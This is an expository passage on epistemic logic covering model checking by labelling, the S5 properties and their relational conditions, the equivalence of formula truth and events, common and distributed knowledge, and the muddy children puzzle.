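2. Take the subformulas in order, and label each state with the subformula if it is true there and with its negation if not. For a letter, look up $\pi$. For a negation or conjunction, use the labels the state already has. For $K_i\psi$, check whether every state in agent $i$'s cell has the label $\psi$.
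3. After labelling the states with $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$, read off the label at $s$.

The running time is at most proportional to $|\varphi| \cdot \|M\|$, where $|\varphi|$ is the number of symbols in the formula and $\|M\|$ is the size of the structure. This size is the number of states plus, for each agent, the number of pairs of states $(s,t)$ such that the agent considers $t$ possible at $s$. The three-state model has three states and five such pairs for each agent, so its size is 13.

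The product comes from multiplying the number of subformulas by the number of steps each one takes. Each subformula has a main symbol: a letter, ¬, ∧ or some $K_i$. Different subformulas have different occurrences as their main symbols, so there are at most $|\varphi|$ subformulas. Labelling all the states with a letter, a negation or a conjunction takes a fixed number of steps per state. For $K_i\psi$ the algorithm also looks once at each of agent $i$'s pairs. So each subformula takes a number of steps at most proportional to $\|M\|$.

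Storing the labels saves time. In the card game, a formula might have 20 nested operators, $K_1K_2K_1K_2\dots$, in front of "agent 1 holds A, B or C". If we start from the whole formula and apply the clauses downwards without storing labels, each operator doubles the number of evaluations because every cell has two members, so we check the innermost formula $2^{20}$ times, or just over a million. The labelling algorithm looks up two labels at each of six states for each operator, which makes 240 lookups for all 20.

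A good bound is less useful when the structure is enormous. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, warn that a model with only one agent and $n$ primitive propositions may have $2^n$ states. With 30 propositions, that is about a billion. *Completeness and Complexity* points out another assumption, that looking up the truth value of a primitive proposition takes a fixed amount of time. If the states are chess positions and $p$ stands for "White can win from this position", a single entry of $\pi$ may be very hard to compute. For infinite structures, there is no general procedure for working out whether a formula is true.

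The method is still used for richer languages. *Epistemic Skills* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the set of all states where a formula is true, then checks whether the given state belongs to it. The paper extends this algorithm to operators for group knowledge and for changes in the model. The computed set is an event, so the same calculation can also be done with events throughout.

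### Deals that both players can rule out

The clause for $K_i$ uses only the states in the agent's cell, but a formula with nested operators can depend on states outside that cell. This is why a model of the actual deal (A,B) in the card game has to include (B,C), even though both agents can rule it out.

Take the formula $K_1\neg K_2 1A$: agent 1 knows that agent 2 does not know that agent 1 holds A. *A Model for Knowledge* gives it as an example of a formula that is true at (A,B). To check this, we need $\neg K_2 1A$ to be true at both deals in agent 1's cell:

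- At (A,B), agent 2's cell is {(A,B), (C,B)}. Agent 1 holds C in the second of these, so agent 2 does not know $1A$.
- At (A,C), agent 2's cell is {(A,C), (B,C)}. Agent 1 holds B in the second of these, so again agent 2 does not know $1A$.

Suppose we delete (B,C). Agent 2's cell at (A,C) shrinks to {(A,C)}, and $K_2 1A$ becomes true there. Then $K_1\neg K_2 1A$ is false at (A,B), which means that agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 knows agent 1's card, even though agent 2 could not find it out under the rules of the game.

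The deal (B,A) is even farther from (A,B). The six deals form a ring, (A,B), (A,C), (B,C), (B,A), (C,A), (C,B), in which neighbors alternately share a cell of agent 1 and a cell of agent 2, and (B,A) is three steps from (A,B) in either direction. Deleting (B,A) does not affect $K_1\neg K_2 1A$ at (A,B), but it does affect $K_1K_2\neg K_1 2C$, which means "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that agent 1 does not know that agent 2 holds C". This formula is true at (A,B) in the full model. Without (B,A), agent 1's cell at (B,C) would be {(B,C)}, so agent 1 would know $2C$ there, and the formula would be false at (A,B).

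Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define the modal depth of a formula as, in effect, the largest number of $K$s nested inside one another. Each $K$ takes us at most one step from the current state, so a formula of depth $k$ depends only on states within $k$ steps of where we evaluate it. This is why it took three nested operators to make (B,A) matter. Formulas can have any depth, so any state we can reach may matter, however many steps it takes and whichever agents' cells we pass through. A reachable state can still be redundant if it duplicates another. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example of a finite and an infinite structure that satisfy the same formulas.

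Gammie proves in Isabelle that deleting every state unreachable from $s$ does not change the truth value of any formula at $s$. Logicians call this the generated model property. In the card game, every deal is reachable from every other, so this result does not let us delete any of them.

### Validity

A formula is valid in a structure $M$ if it is true at every state of $M$. It is valid, without qualification, if it is valid in every structure, and it is satisfiable if it is true at some state of some structure. So $\varphi$ is valid exactly when $\neg\varphi$ is not satisfiable. Validity depends on which structures we allow, and for now we allow only those with partitions.

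Van Ditmarsch and colleagues offer four similar formulas as an exercise in telling valid from invalid:

- $K_1p \vee \neg K_1p$ is valid, because $K_1p$ is either true or false.
- $K_1p \vee K_1\neg p$ means that agent 1 knows whether $p$. It is not valid, since it is false at $s$ in the three-state model.
- $K_1(p \vee \neg p)$ is valid, because $p \vee \neg p$ is true at every state in any cell.
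- $K_1p \vee \neg K_1\neg p$ is not valid. An agent who knows $p$ also considers it possible, so the formula amounts to "agent 1 considers $p$ possible", and it is false wherever agent 1 knows that $p$ is false.

The labelling algorithm can determine whether a formula is valid in one finite structure, but there are infinitely many structures. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues explain, any satisfiable formula $\varphi$ is true at some state of a structure with at most $2^{|\varphi|}$ states. We can therefore, in principle, find out whether $\varphi$ is valid by searching all the structures up to that size for a state where $\neg\varphi$ is true. This proves that an algorithm for validity exists, but the search is impractical because even a formula of ten symbols would require searching structures with up to about a thousand states.

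### Where the S5 properties come from

The S5 properties of knowledge follow from partitions, but a partition combines several assumptions. To see which property needs which assumption, let $R_i$ be any relation between states, and read $s R_i t$ as "at $s$, agent $i$ considers $t$ possible". Then $K_i\varphi$ is true at $s$ exactly when $\varphi$ is true at every $t$ such that $s R_i t$.

| Property | Statement | What R_i must be |
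|---|---|---|
| Distribution | $(K_i\varphi \wedge K_i(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi)) \Rightarrow K_i\psi$ | any relation |
| Generalization | if $\varphi$ is valid in $M$, so is $K_i\varphi$ | any relation |
| Truth | $K_i\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$ | reflexive |
| Positive introspection | $K_i\varphi \Rightarrow K_iK_i\varphi$ | transitive |
| Negative introspection | $\neg K_i\varphi \Rightarrow K_i\neg K_i\varphi$ | symmetric and transitive |

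Knowledge distributes over implication, whichever states an agent considers possible. If agent $i$ knows both $\varphi$ and $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$ at $s$, then both are true at every state $i$ considers possible at $s$. So $\psi$ is also true at all of these states, which means $i$ knows $\psi$ at $s$.

*Generalization.* If $\varphi$ is true at every state of $M$, it is true at every state that $i$ considers possible, so $K_i\varphi$ is also true at every state of $M$. This is different from $\varphi \Rightarrow K_i\varphi$, which would mean that agents know everything that is true. For example, at $s$ in the three-state model, $p$ is true but $K_1p$ is false.

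The truth property follows from reflexivity, which means that $s$ is one of the states $i$ considers possible at $s$. If $\varphi$ is true at all of these states, it is true at $s$.

Positive introspection follows from the transitivity of $R_i$. Suppose $K_i\varphi$ is true at $s$, and let $s R_i t$. If $t R_i u$, then $s R_i u$ by transitivity, so $\varphi$ is true at $u$. This holds for every such $u$, so $K_i\varphi$ is true at $t$. That holds for every such $t$, so $K_iK_i\varphi$ is true at $s$.

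*Negative introspection.* Suppose $K_i\varphi$ is false at $s$. Then $\varphi$ is false at some $u$ with $s R_i u$. If $s R_i t$, then $t R_i s$ by symmetry, and so $t R_i u$ by transitivity. Hence $K_i\varphi$ is false at $t$ too. Since this holds for every state $t$ the agent considers possible at $s$, $K_i\neg K_i\varphi$ is true at $s$.

*Completeness and Complexity* shows how these assumptions can fail with the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son is taking drugs, even though his son is. The actual state is then not among those Fred considers possible, so the relation is not reflexive, and Fred "knows" something false. Many philosophers would call this belief rather than knowledge.

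In the other story, Fred's wife Harriet has told him that she is visiting Alice, and he has forgotten. At this actual state $a$, he considers possible a state $b$ in which she said she was visiting her brother Bob. But if she had said that, he would have remembered, because she and Bob had just had a fight. Fred therefore considers $b$ possible at $a$ but does not consider $a$ possible at $b$, so the relation is not symmetric. If he also considers $a$ possible at $a$, negative introspection fails. At $a$ he does not know that Harriet mentioned Bob, but he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because at $b$ he would know it. With a little more thought he could work out from his lack of memory that $b$ is not the actual state, but, as the textbook remarks, people do not always do this.

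Philosophers have objected to both kinds of introspection on more general grounds, though few dispute that whatever is known is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Hintikka's argument against symmetry, which is that a state in which an agent has learned more is an alternative to its present state, but the present state is not an alternative to that later one. Timothy Williamson argues against positive introspection for knowledge that comes from slightly inexact observation.

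The implications in the table don't always hold in reverse. A structure in which knowledge always implies truth can have a relation that isn't reflexive. *Completeness and Complexity* gives an example with one agent, one letter $p$, and two states, $s$ and $t$. At both states, $p$ is true and the agent considers only $t$ possible. The relation isn't reflexive, since the agent does not consider $s$ possible at $s$. But the same formulas are true at $s$ and $t$, so whatever the agent knows is true at both, and all the S5 properties hold.

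If we change the interpretation so that $p$ is false at $s$, the agent knows $p$ at $s$ although it is false. Under the first interpretation, the formulas did not show that the pair $(s,s)$ was missing from the relation. To recover the relation from the formulas, we have to consider all interpretations at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore states the result for frames, which have no interpretation. The formula $K_i\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$ is valid under every interpretation on a frame exactly when the relation is reflexive. Positive introspection corresponds to transitivity in the same way.

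### Agents as perfect reasoners

Distribution and generalization hold whatever possibility relation we choose. Together they mean that agents know every valid formula and every logical consequence of what they know, which logicians call logical omniscience. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* treats this as a defect of the standard semantics that has little to do with the number of agents.

Unlike any real person, every agent in a Kripke structure knows every tautology at every state, even though deciding whether a long propositional formula is a tautology can take a great deal of computation. The idealization is stronger with several agents, because it is also common knowledge among them that they are all perfect reasoners. If $\varphi$ is valid, so is $K_2\varphi$, and therefore so are $K_1K_2\varphi$, $K_2K_1K_2\varphi$ and so on.

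The usual reply is that $K_i\varphi$ means only that $\varphi$ follows from agent $i$'s information. On this reading, distribution is harmless, because if $\varphi$ and $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$ both follow from some information, so does $\psi$. The reading suits many of the cases that interest computer scientists, because the agents in them need not be able to reason. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, for example, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) count even wires and message buffers as agents.

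The reply works less well when an agent has to act on the knowledge. *A Model for Knowledge* gives the example of a child who has to say whether their own forehead is muddy and has enough information to settle the question. The child "knows" the answer in the sense of $K_i$, but a child who is not very bright may fail to work it out. To predict what the child will say, we must either assume that the child reasons perfectly or define knowledge differently.

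Some logicians change the definition, for instance by also requiring the agent to be aware of the formula. Such changes have their own problems. Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that two solutions Hintikka proposed fail. He thinks that a third, by Max Cresswell, can avoid some of its unwelcome consequences, but only by becoming a theory on which knowledge is a relation to sentences. Defenders of possible worlds have often criticized such theories.

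## Why truth values and events give the same result

The truth clauses and the labelling algorithm work through states one at a time. We can instead start with the event $V(p)$ of each letter and build the event of a longer formula using the set operations of the partition model. Both methods give the same result for every formula if they start from the same interpretation.

### Extending V from letters to formulas

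The function $V$ assigns events only to letters. Let $\overline{V}$ be the function that assigns an event to every formula as follows:

- $\overline{V}(p) = V(p)$
- $\overline{V}(\neg\varphi) = S \setminus \overline{V}(\varphi)$, the complement
- $\overline{V}(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \overline{V}(\varphi) \cap \overline{V}(\psi)$
- $\overline{V}(K_i\varphi) = \mathbf{K}_i(\overline{V}(\varphi))$

These rules make the event of $\varphi \vee \psi$ the union of $\overline{V}(\varphi)$ and $\overline{V}(\psi)$. The event of $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$ consists of the states outside $\overline{V}(\varphi)$ or inside $\overline{V}(\psi)$. It equals $S$ exactly when $\overline{V}(\varphi) \subseteq \overline{V}(\psi)$.

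Halpern's 1999 paper uses this correspondence to translate axioms about formulas into axioms about events. For example, $K_i\varphi \Rightarrow K_iK_i\varphi$ becomes $\mathbf{K}_i(E) \subseteq \mathbf{K}_i(\mathbf{K}_i(E))$. The translated axiom covers every event, including any that no formula expresses.

Nothing in the definition of $\overline{V}$ mentions truth. The truth clauses give each formula an event of their own, the set of states where it is true:

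$$[\![\varphi]\!] = \{s \in S : (M,s) \models \varphi\}$$

The equivalence theorem is that $\overline{V}(\varphi) = [\![\varphi]\!]$ for every formula $\varphi$. In other words, $s \in \overline{V}(\varphi)$ if and only if $(M,s) \models \varphi$.

### The proof

*A Model for Knowledge* leaves the proof as an exercise. The proof is by induction on the structure of formulas, with one case for each kind of formula.

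*Letters.* By the definitions of $\overline{V}$ and $V$ and the truth clause for letters,

$$s \in \overline{V}(p) \iff s \in V(p) \iff \pi(s,p) = \text{true} \iff (M,s) \models p$$

For the other cases, assume that the theorem holds for $\varphi$ and $\psi$ at every state.

*Negation.* A state is in the complement of a set exactly when it is not in the set, so

$$s \in \overline{V}(\neg\varphi) \iff s \notin \overline{V}(\varphi) \iff \text{not } (M,s) \models \varphi \iff (M,s) \models \neg\varphi$$

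The middle step uses the assumption about $\varphi$, and the last is the truth clause for "not".

*Conjunction.* The set $\overline{V}(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ is the intersection of $\overline{V}(\varphi)$ and $\overline{V}(\psi)$, so it contains $s$ if and only if both sets do. By assumption, this holds if and only if $(M,s) \models \varphi$ and $(M,s) \models \psi$, which is the definition of $(M,s) \models \varphi \wedge \psi$.

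*Knowledge.* Here we need the assumption at states other than $s$:

$$\begin{aligned}
s \in \overline{V}(K_i\varphi) &\iff s \in \mathbf{K}_i(\overline{V}(\varphi)) \\
&\iff P_i(s) \subseteq \overline{V}(\varphi) \\
&\iff t \in \overline{V}(\varphi) \text{ for every } t \in P_i(s) \\
&\iff (M,t) \models \varphi \text{ for every } t \in P_i(s) \\
&\iff (M,s) \models K_i\varphi
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines use the definitions of $\overline{V}$ and $\mathbf{K}_i$, and the third uses the definition of a subset. The fourth uses the assumption about $\varphi$ at every state $t$ in the cell, and the fifth uses the truth clause for $K_i$. This completes the proof.

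The proof never uses the fact that the cells form a partition. If we replace $P_i(s)$ with the set of states that agent $i$ considers possible at $s$, the same argument works for any possibility relation, including Fred's.

### The long formula, using sets

Since $\overline{V}(\varphi)$ and $[\![\varphi]\!]$ are the same event, we can write $[\![\varphi]\!]$ for both and use whichever definition is easier. The formula for the situation at $s$ in the three-state model was

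$$p \wedge \neg K_1p \wedge K_2p \wedge K_1(K_2p \vee K_2\neg p) \wedge \neg K_2\neg K_1p$$

Agent 1's cells are $\{s,t\}$ and $\{u\}$, agent 2's are $\{s,u\}$ and $\{t\}$, and $V(p) = \{s,u\}$. The events of the five parts are:

- $[\![p]\!] = \{s,u\}$.
- $[\![K_1p]\!] = \mathbf{K}_1(\{s,u\}) = \{u\}$, so $[\![\neg K_1p]\!] = \{s,t\}$.
- $[\![K_2p]\!] = \mathbf{K}_2(\{s,u\}) = \{s,u\}$.
- $[\![K_2\neg p]\!] = \mathbf{K}_2(\{t\}) = \{t\}$, so $[\![K_2p \vee K_2\neg p]\!] = \{s,u\} \cup \{t\} = S$, and $\mathbf{K}_1(S) = S$.
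- $[\![K_2\neg K_1p]\!] = \mathbf{K}_2(\{s,t\}) = \{t\}$, so $[\![\neg K_2\neg K_1p]\!] = \{s,u\}$.

The event of the whole formula is the intersection of these five:

$$\{s,u\} \cap \{s,t\} \cap \{s,u\} \cap S \cap \{s,u\} = \{s\}$$

As before, the formula is true at $s$ and nowhere else.

### Why there is only one extension

Could we have extended $V$ to all formulas in some other way? Not if the extension has to respect the meanings of "not", "and" and "knows". Let $f$ be any function from formulas to events that agrees with $V$ on the letters and satisfies

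$$f(\neg\varphi) = S \setminus f(\varphi), \quad f(\varphi \wedge \psi) = f(\varphi) \cap f(\psi), \quad f(K_i\varphi) = \mathbf{K}_i(f(\varphi))$$

Then $f$ and $\overline{V}$ agree on the primitive propositions. If they agree on $\varphi$, they also agree on $K_i\varphi$, since $f(K_i\varphi) = \mathbf{K}_i(f(\varphi)) = \mathbf{K}_i(\overline{V}(\varphi)) = \overline{V}(K_i\varphi)$. The same argument works for negations and conjunctions, so $f = \overline{V}$ by induction.

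Without the condition on $K_i$, other extensions would be possible. One of them drops every $K_i$, so $K_1p$ has the same event as $p$. It satisfies the conditions on "not" and "and", but it makes the agents know everything that is true. In the three-state model, it assigns $\{s,u\}$ to $K_1p$ instead of $\{u\}$.

The equivalence theorem also follows from uniqueness. As *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic* (2025) explains, Kripke semantics defines truth at a world and then derives a map from formulas to sets of worlds, while algebraic semantics maps letters to propositions and extends that map to formulas. The first map satisfies all the conditions on $f$ because of the truth clauses, and the second satisfies them by definition, so the two maps are the same.

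The result does not depend on having just two truth values. *On the Minimum Many-Valued Modal Logic over a Finite Residuated Lattice* (2008) allows intermediate values, and each valuation of the letters still has a unique extension to all formulas. The value of "necessarily $\varphi$" at a world combines values from all worlds, possibly infinitely many, so the paper requires every set of values to have a greatest lower bound. With only true and false, this bound always exists, since it is true if all the values are true and false otherwise.

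### Translating between the two kinds of structure

We turn a Kripke structure $M = (S, P_1, \dots, P_n, \pi)$ into a partition model $A_M$ by deleting $\pi$. If $M$ has equivalence relations instead of partitions, we first convert them to partitions.

To go the other way, from the partition model $A$ to a Kripke structure, we also have to choose a set of letters $\Phi$ and an interpretation $\pi$ of them. Adding $\pi$ to $A$ gives the Kripke structure $M_{A,\pi}$. *A Model for Knowledge* notes that concrete examples typically come with names for important events, such as "Alice wins the game", and that we can use these names as letters.

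If we add any interpretation to $A$ and then delete it, we get $A$ back. Deleting $\pi$ from $M$ leaves $A_M$, which does not record $\pi$, so we can recover $M$ only if we remember $\pi$ and put it back. The three-state partition model gives eight different Kripke structures with the single letter $p$, and the card game's partition model gives $2^{36}$ with its six letters. The one-to-one correspondence is therefore between Kripke structures and pairs consisting of a partition model and an interpretation.

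For example, whether agent 1 knows $p$ at $s$ in the three-state model depends on which of the eight interpretations we choose. The equivalence between truth values and events therefore holds relative to a given interpretation. Without an interpretation, a formula such as $K_1p$ has neither a truth value at $s$ nor an event.

People who call the two approaches equivalent don't always mention this condition. *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) describes propositions with modal operators and events with functions on events as two equivalent ways of defining knowledge. This is harmless in the paper's setting, where a state is a moment in a possible history of a system, and a fact such as "the car has arrived at the car wash" already corresponds to a definite set of such moments. Aumann, in *Interactive epistemology I*, more cautiously calls the approaches "in a sense equivalent".

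The claim that a set of formulas describing a situation is equivalent to a single model is more controversial. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) objects to replacing such a set with a model, and argues that most sets have no model that matches them exactly. For instance, a description may leave open whether $p$ is true, but $p$ must be either true or false at any state that represents the situation. This does not affect the theorem above, which starts with a structure, not a description.

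### Knowledge in groups

The same method works for group knowledge. *A Model for Knowledge* adds three operators to the language for each nonempty group $G$ of agents. $E_G\varphi$ means that everyone in $G$ knows $\varphi$, $C_G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is common knowledge in $G$, and $D_G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is distributed knowledge in $G$, which roughly means that the members would know $\varphi$ if they pooled their information. Each operator has a counterpart for events. Since $E$ now stands for "everyone", let $X$ be any event.

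| Operator | The formula is true at s if | Counterpart for events |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows | $K_i\varphi$ is true at $s$ for every $i$ in $G$ | $\mathbf{E}_G(X) = \bigcap_{i \in G} \mathbf{K}_i(X)$ |
| Common knowledge | $E_G^k\varphi$ is true at $s$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ | $\mathbf{C}_G(X) = \bigcap_{k \geq 1} \mathbf{E}_G^k(X)$ |
| Distributed knowledge | $\varphi$ is true at every state in $\bigcap_{i \in G} P_i(s)$ | $\mathbf{D}_G(X) = \{s : \bigcap_{i \in G} P_i(s) \subseteq X\}$ |

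$E_G^k\varphi$ is $\varphi$ with $k$ copies of $E_G$ in front of it, and $\mathbf{E}_G^k(X)$ is the result of applying $\mathbf{E}_G$ to $X$ $k$ times.

To extend $\overline{V}$ to the larger language, let $\overline{V}(E_G\varphi) = \mathbf{E}_G(\overline{V}(\varphi))$, and likewise for the other two operators. The proof needs three more cases, and in each we again assume that the theorem holds for $\varphi$ at every state.

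For the operator $E_G$ ("everyone in $G$ knows"), a state $s$ is in $\mathbf{E}_G(\overline{V}(\varphi))$ if and only if it is in $\mathbf{K}_i(\overline{V}(\varphi))$ for every $i$ in $G$. By the case for $K_i$, this holds if and only if $(M,s) \models K_i\varphi$ for every $i$ in $G$, which is the truth condition for $E_G\varphi$.

*Common knowledge.* For large $k$, the formula $E_G^k\varphi$ is longer than $C_G\varphi$, so we can't simply assume the theorem for it. But we have assumed it for $\varphi$, and the case just proved extends it to $E_G\varphi$, then to $E_G^2\varphi$, and so on for every $k$. Therefore

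$$\begin{aligned}
s \in \mathbf{C}_G(\overline{V}(\varphi)) &\iff s \in \mathbf{E}_G^k(\overline{V}(\varphi)) \text{ for every } k \geq 1 \\
&\iff (M,s) \models E_G^k\varphi \text{ for every } k \geq 1 \\
&\iff (M,s) \models C_G\varphi
\end{aligned}$$

*Distributed knowledge.* The proof is the same as for $K_i$, with $\bigcap_{i \in G} P_i(s)$ in place of $P_i(s)$.

Logicians need a new symbol for common knowledge because a formula can't contain infinitely many conjuncts. Game theorists can define it without extending their framework, because the intersection of infinitely many events is also an event.

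### The finest common coarsening

The definition of common knowledge involves an infinite series of conditions. In a 1976 paper, Aumann replaced them with a single condition, using a partition built from the agents' partitions.

One partition is a *coarsening* of another, and the other is a *refinement* of it, if each of its cells is a union of the other's cells. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that a coarsening corresponds to weakly less information at every state. The *finest common coarsening* of the agents' partitions, also called their meet, is the common coarsening that refines all the others.

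To construct the finest common coarsening of the partitions of the agents in $G$, put $s$ and $t$ in the same cell if a chain of steps leads from $s$ to $t$, where each step stays within a cell of some agent in $G$. The result coarsens each agent's partition, since one step is enough to reach any state in the same cell of that partition. It is the finest common coarsening because no single step leaves a cell of any other common coarsening, so no chain of steps does either.

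Now write $Q(s)$ for the cell of the meet that contains $s$. Each application of $\mathbf{E}_G$ looks one step further, so $s$ is in $\mathbf{E}_G^k(X)$ exactly when every state we can reach from $s$ in $k$ steps is in $X$. Taking all values of $k$ together,

$$s \in \mathbf{C}_G(X) \iff Q(s) \subseteq X$$

This has the same form as the definition of $\mathbf{K}_i$. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) says in substance that an event is common knowledge exactly when an individual whose partition was the meet would know it. *A Model for Knowledge* describes common knowledge as what "any fool" knows, and the fool is this imaginary individual. Common knowledge therefore has all the S5 properties.

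In the three-state model, agent 1 links $s$ to $t$ and agent 2 links $s$ to $u$, so the meet has a single cell, $\{s,t,u\}$. Only the event $S$ is ever common knowledge. For example, "it is sunny" has the event $\{s,u\}$, and

$$\mathbf{E}_G(\{s,u\}) = \{u\} \cap \{s,u\} = \{u\}, \qquad \mathbf{E}_G(\{u\}) = \{u\} \cap \varnothing = \varnothing$$

At $u$ both agents know that it is sunny, but there is no state where they both know that they both know it. The statement "agent 2 knows whether it is sunny" corresponds to the event $S$, so it is common knowledge at every state.

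Gonczarowski and Moses instead describe $\mathbf{C}_G(X)$ as the greatest fixed point of the function that maps an event $Y$ to $\mathbf{E}_G(X \cap Y)$, where a fixed point is an event that the function maps to itself. For $X = \{s,u\}$, the function maps $S$ to $\{u\}$, $\{u\}$ to $\varnothing$, and $\varnothing$ to itself. Its only fixed point is $\varnothing$. For $X = S$, both $\varnothing$ and $S$ are fixed points, so the definition has to specify the greatest one.

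Gonczarowski and Moses chose events because they make fixed points easier to formulate. In terms of formulas, the corresponding function takes $\psi$ to $E_G(\varphi \wedge \psi)$. This function has no fixed point if formulas are treated as strings, because the new formula is always longer than $\psi$. For example, $C_G\varphi$ and $E_G(\varphi \wedge C_G\varphi)$ are different strings, although they have the same event.

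### The coarsest common refinement

Distributed knowledge uses the *coarsest common refinement*, or join, of the agents' partitions. Its cells are the non-empty intersections of one cell from each agent in $G$, so the cell containing $s$ is $\bigcap_{i \in G} P_i(s)$. The join is a common refinement by construction, and it is the coarsest because in any common refinement the cell containing $s$ lies inside $P_i(s)$ for every $i$ in $G$, and so inside their intersection. The definition of $\mathbf{D}_G$ is therefore the definition of knowledge for someone whose partition is the join, whom *A Model for Knowledge* calls a "wise man". According to *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023), a group cannot know less than the fool (its common knowledge) or more than the wise man (its distributed knowledge).

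In the three-state model, the join has the cells $\{s\}$, $\{t\}$ and $\{u\}$. At $s$, agent 1 can rule out $u$ and agent 2 can rule out $t$, so together they can identify the state. Hence $\mathbf{D}_G(X) = X$ for every event $X$, so everything true is distributed knowledge.

Pooling people's information does not always settle whether an event holds. In Aumann's four-state example, person 1's cells are {α,β} and {γ,δ}, and person 2's are {α,β,γ} and {δ}. The join has the cells {α,β}, {γ} and {δ}, so at α even someone with both people's information could not tell whether the event {α,δ} holds. The meet has one cell, containing all four states. Person 2's probability for the event is not the same at all four, so that probability is not common knowledge, and the two people can disagree without contradicting Aumann's theorem.

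Distributed knowledge may stop being true once the agents share their information. At $s$ in the three-state model, agent 2 knows $p$, and agent 1 knows $\neg K_1p$ by negative introspection. So $p \wedge \neg K_1p$, "it is sunny but agent 1 does not know it", is distributed knowledge. If the agents share their information, agent 1 learns that it is sunny, and the formula becomes false. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) discuss this kind of case in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* and explain that distributed knowledge is backward-looking, in that it concerns what the group could discover to have been true before its members shared their information.

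*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) models agents sharing their information. After all the agents have pooled what they know, distributed and common knowledge are the same, because every agent's partition is now the join, and the meet of identical partitions is that same partition. In the three-state model, the event $\{s\}$ becomes common knowledge at $s$, but the event of $p \wedge \neg K_1p$, which was $\{s\}$ before the sharing, is now empty.

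### Pooling formulas instead of states

The equivalence for distributed knowledge depends on defining it by intersecting cells. Galimullin and Kuijer compare this with a less common definition that they call full communication. Under that definition, $\varphi$ is distributed knowledge if it follows logically from all the formulas that members of the group know, excluding formulas that mention distributed knowledge. Whatever is distributed knowledge by full communication is also distributed knowledge by intersection, but the reverse can fail.

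A model with four states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, is enough to show this. Let agent 1's cells be $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, let agent 2's be $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$, and let $p$ be the only letter, true at $a$ and $c$. At $a$, the two agents' cells intersect in $\{a\}$, so $p$ is distributed knowledge there under the intersection definition.

But the agents can't establish $p$ by exchanging formulas. If we swap $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$, both partitions and the interpretation stay the same, so the same formulas are true at $b$ and $d$. Every formula agent 1 knows at $a$ is true at $b$. Every formula agent 2 knows at $a$ is true at $d$, and therefore at $b$. So all the formulas they can pool are true at $b$, and since $p$ is false there, it does not follow from them.

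We now add a letter $q$ that is true only at $a$. At $a$, agent 1 knows $\neg K_1\neg q$, which is true at $a$ and $b$, and agent 2 knows $\neg K_2\neg q$, which is true at $a$ and $d$. Both agents know that if these two formulas are true then so is $p$, because that conditional is true at every state. They can now establish $p$ by exchanging formulas, although neither the partitions nor the event of $p$ has changed.

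Full communication therefore has no counterpart among the operators of a partition model, because it depends on which formulas are available to describe the states. Galimullin and Kuijer do not choose between the two definitions. They treat the difference as a question about how agents share information. Agents may be limited to what they can express in formulas, or they may, for instance, point to the states they have ruled out.

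## Choosing propositions for a concrete situation

To model a real situation, we have to choose the primitive propositions as well as the states and partitions. In the muddy children puzzle, for example, not every fact in the story needs its own proposition.

In Fagin and colleagues' version, some children get mud on their foreheads while playing. Each child can see the other foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly, and answer simultaneously. If $k$ of them are muddy, everyone answers "No" the first $k-1$ times, and the muddy children answer "Yes" the $k$th time.

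### Eight states and four letters

With three children, a state is a triple $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, where $x_i$ is 1 if child $i$ is muddy and 0 otherwise. There are eight such triples. Child $i$ sees everything except $x_i$, so each of child $i$'s cells consists of two states that differ only in $x_i$. Child 1's cells are

- {(0,0,0), (1,0,0)}
- {(0,0,1), (1,0,1)}
- {(0,1,0), (1,1,0)}
- {(0,1,1), (1,1,1)}

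If we draw the states as the corners of a cube, the cells of the three children are its twelve edges, and each child's four edges are parallel.

*A Model for Knowledge* uses four letters for this puzzle:

| Letter | Meaning | Event |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | child 1 is muddy | {(1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1)} |
| $p_2$ | child 2 is muddy | {(0,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1)} |
| $p_3$ | child 3 is muddy | {(0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,1)} |
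| $p$ | at least one child is muddy | every state except (0,0,0) |

The letter $p$ is redundant, because $V(p)$ is the union of the other three events and we could write $p_1 \vee p_2 \vee p_3$ instead. The textbook includes $p$ as a convenient letter for what the father says, and the definition of a Kripke structure doesn't require letters to be independent. But the link between $p$ and the other letters comes from this interpretation, not from logic, so $p \Leftrightarrow (p_1 \vee p_2 \vee p_3)$ is valid in this structure but not in many others. A modeller who uses $p$ therefore has to make sure that $V(p)$ is right, whereas the truth clauses determine where the disjunction is true from the values of $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$.

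Suppose that children 1 and 3 are muddy, so the actual state is (1,0,1). Child 1's cell is {(0,0,1), (1,0,1)}. Because child 1 can see the mud on child 3, $p_3$ is true at both states, so $K_1p_3$ is true. But $p_1$ is false at (0,0,1) and true at (1,0,1), so $K_1p_1$ and $K_1\neg p_1$ are both false. Child 1 therefore does not know whether child 1 is muddy.

### What the father's announcement changes

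At (1,0,1) every child can see at least one muddy forehead, so they all know $p$ before the father announces it. But child 1 considers (0,0,1) possible, and at (0,0,1) child 3 would consider (0,0,0) possible, where $p$ is false. So $K_1K_3p$ is false at (1,0,1) before the announcement. The announcement therefore still gives the children new information, because it makes $p$ common knowledge.

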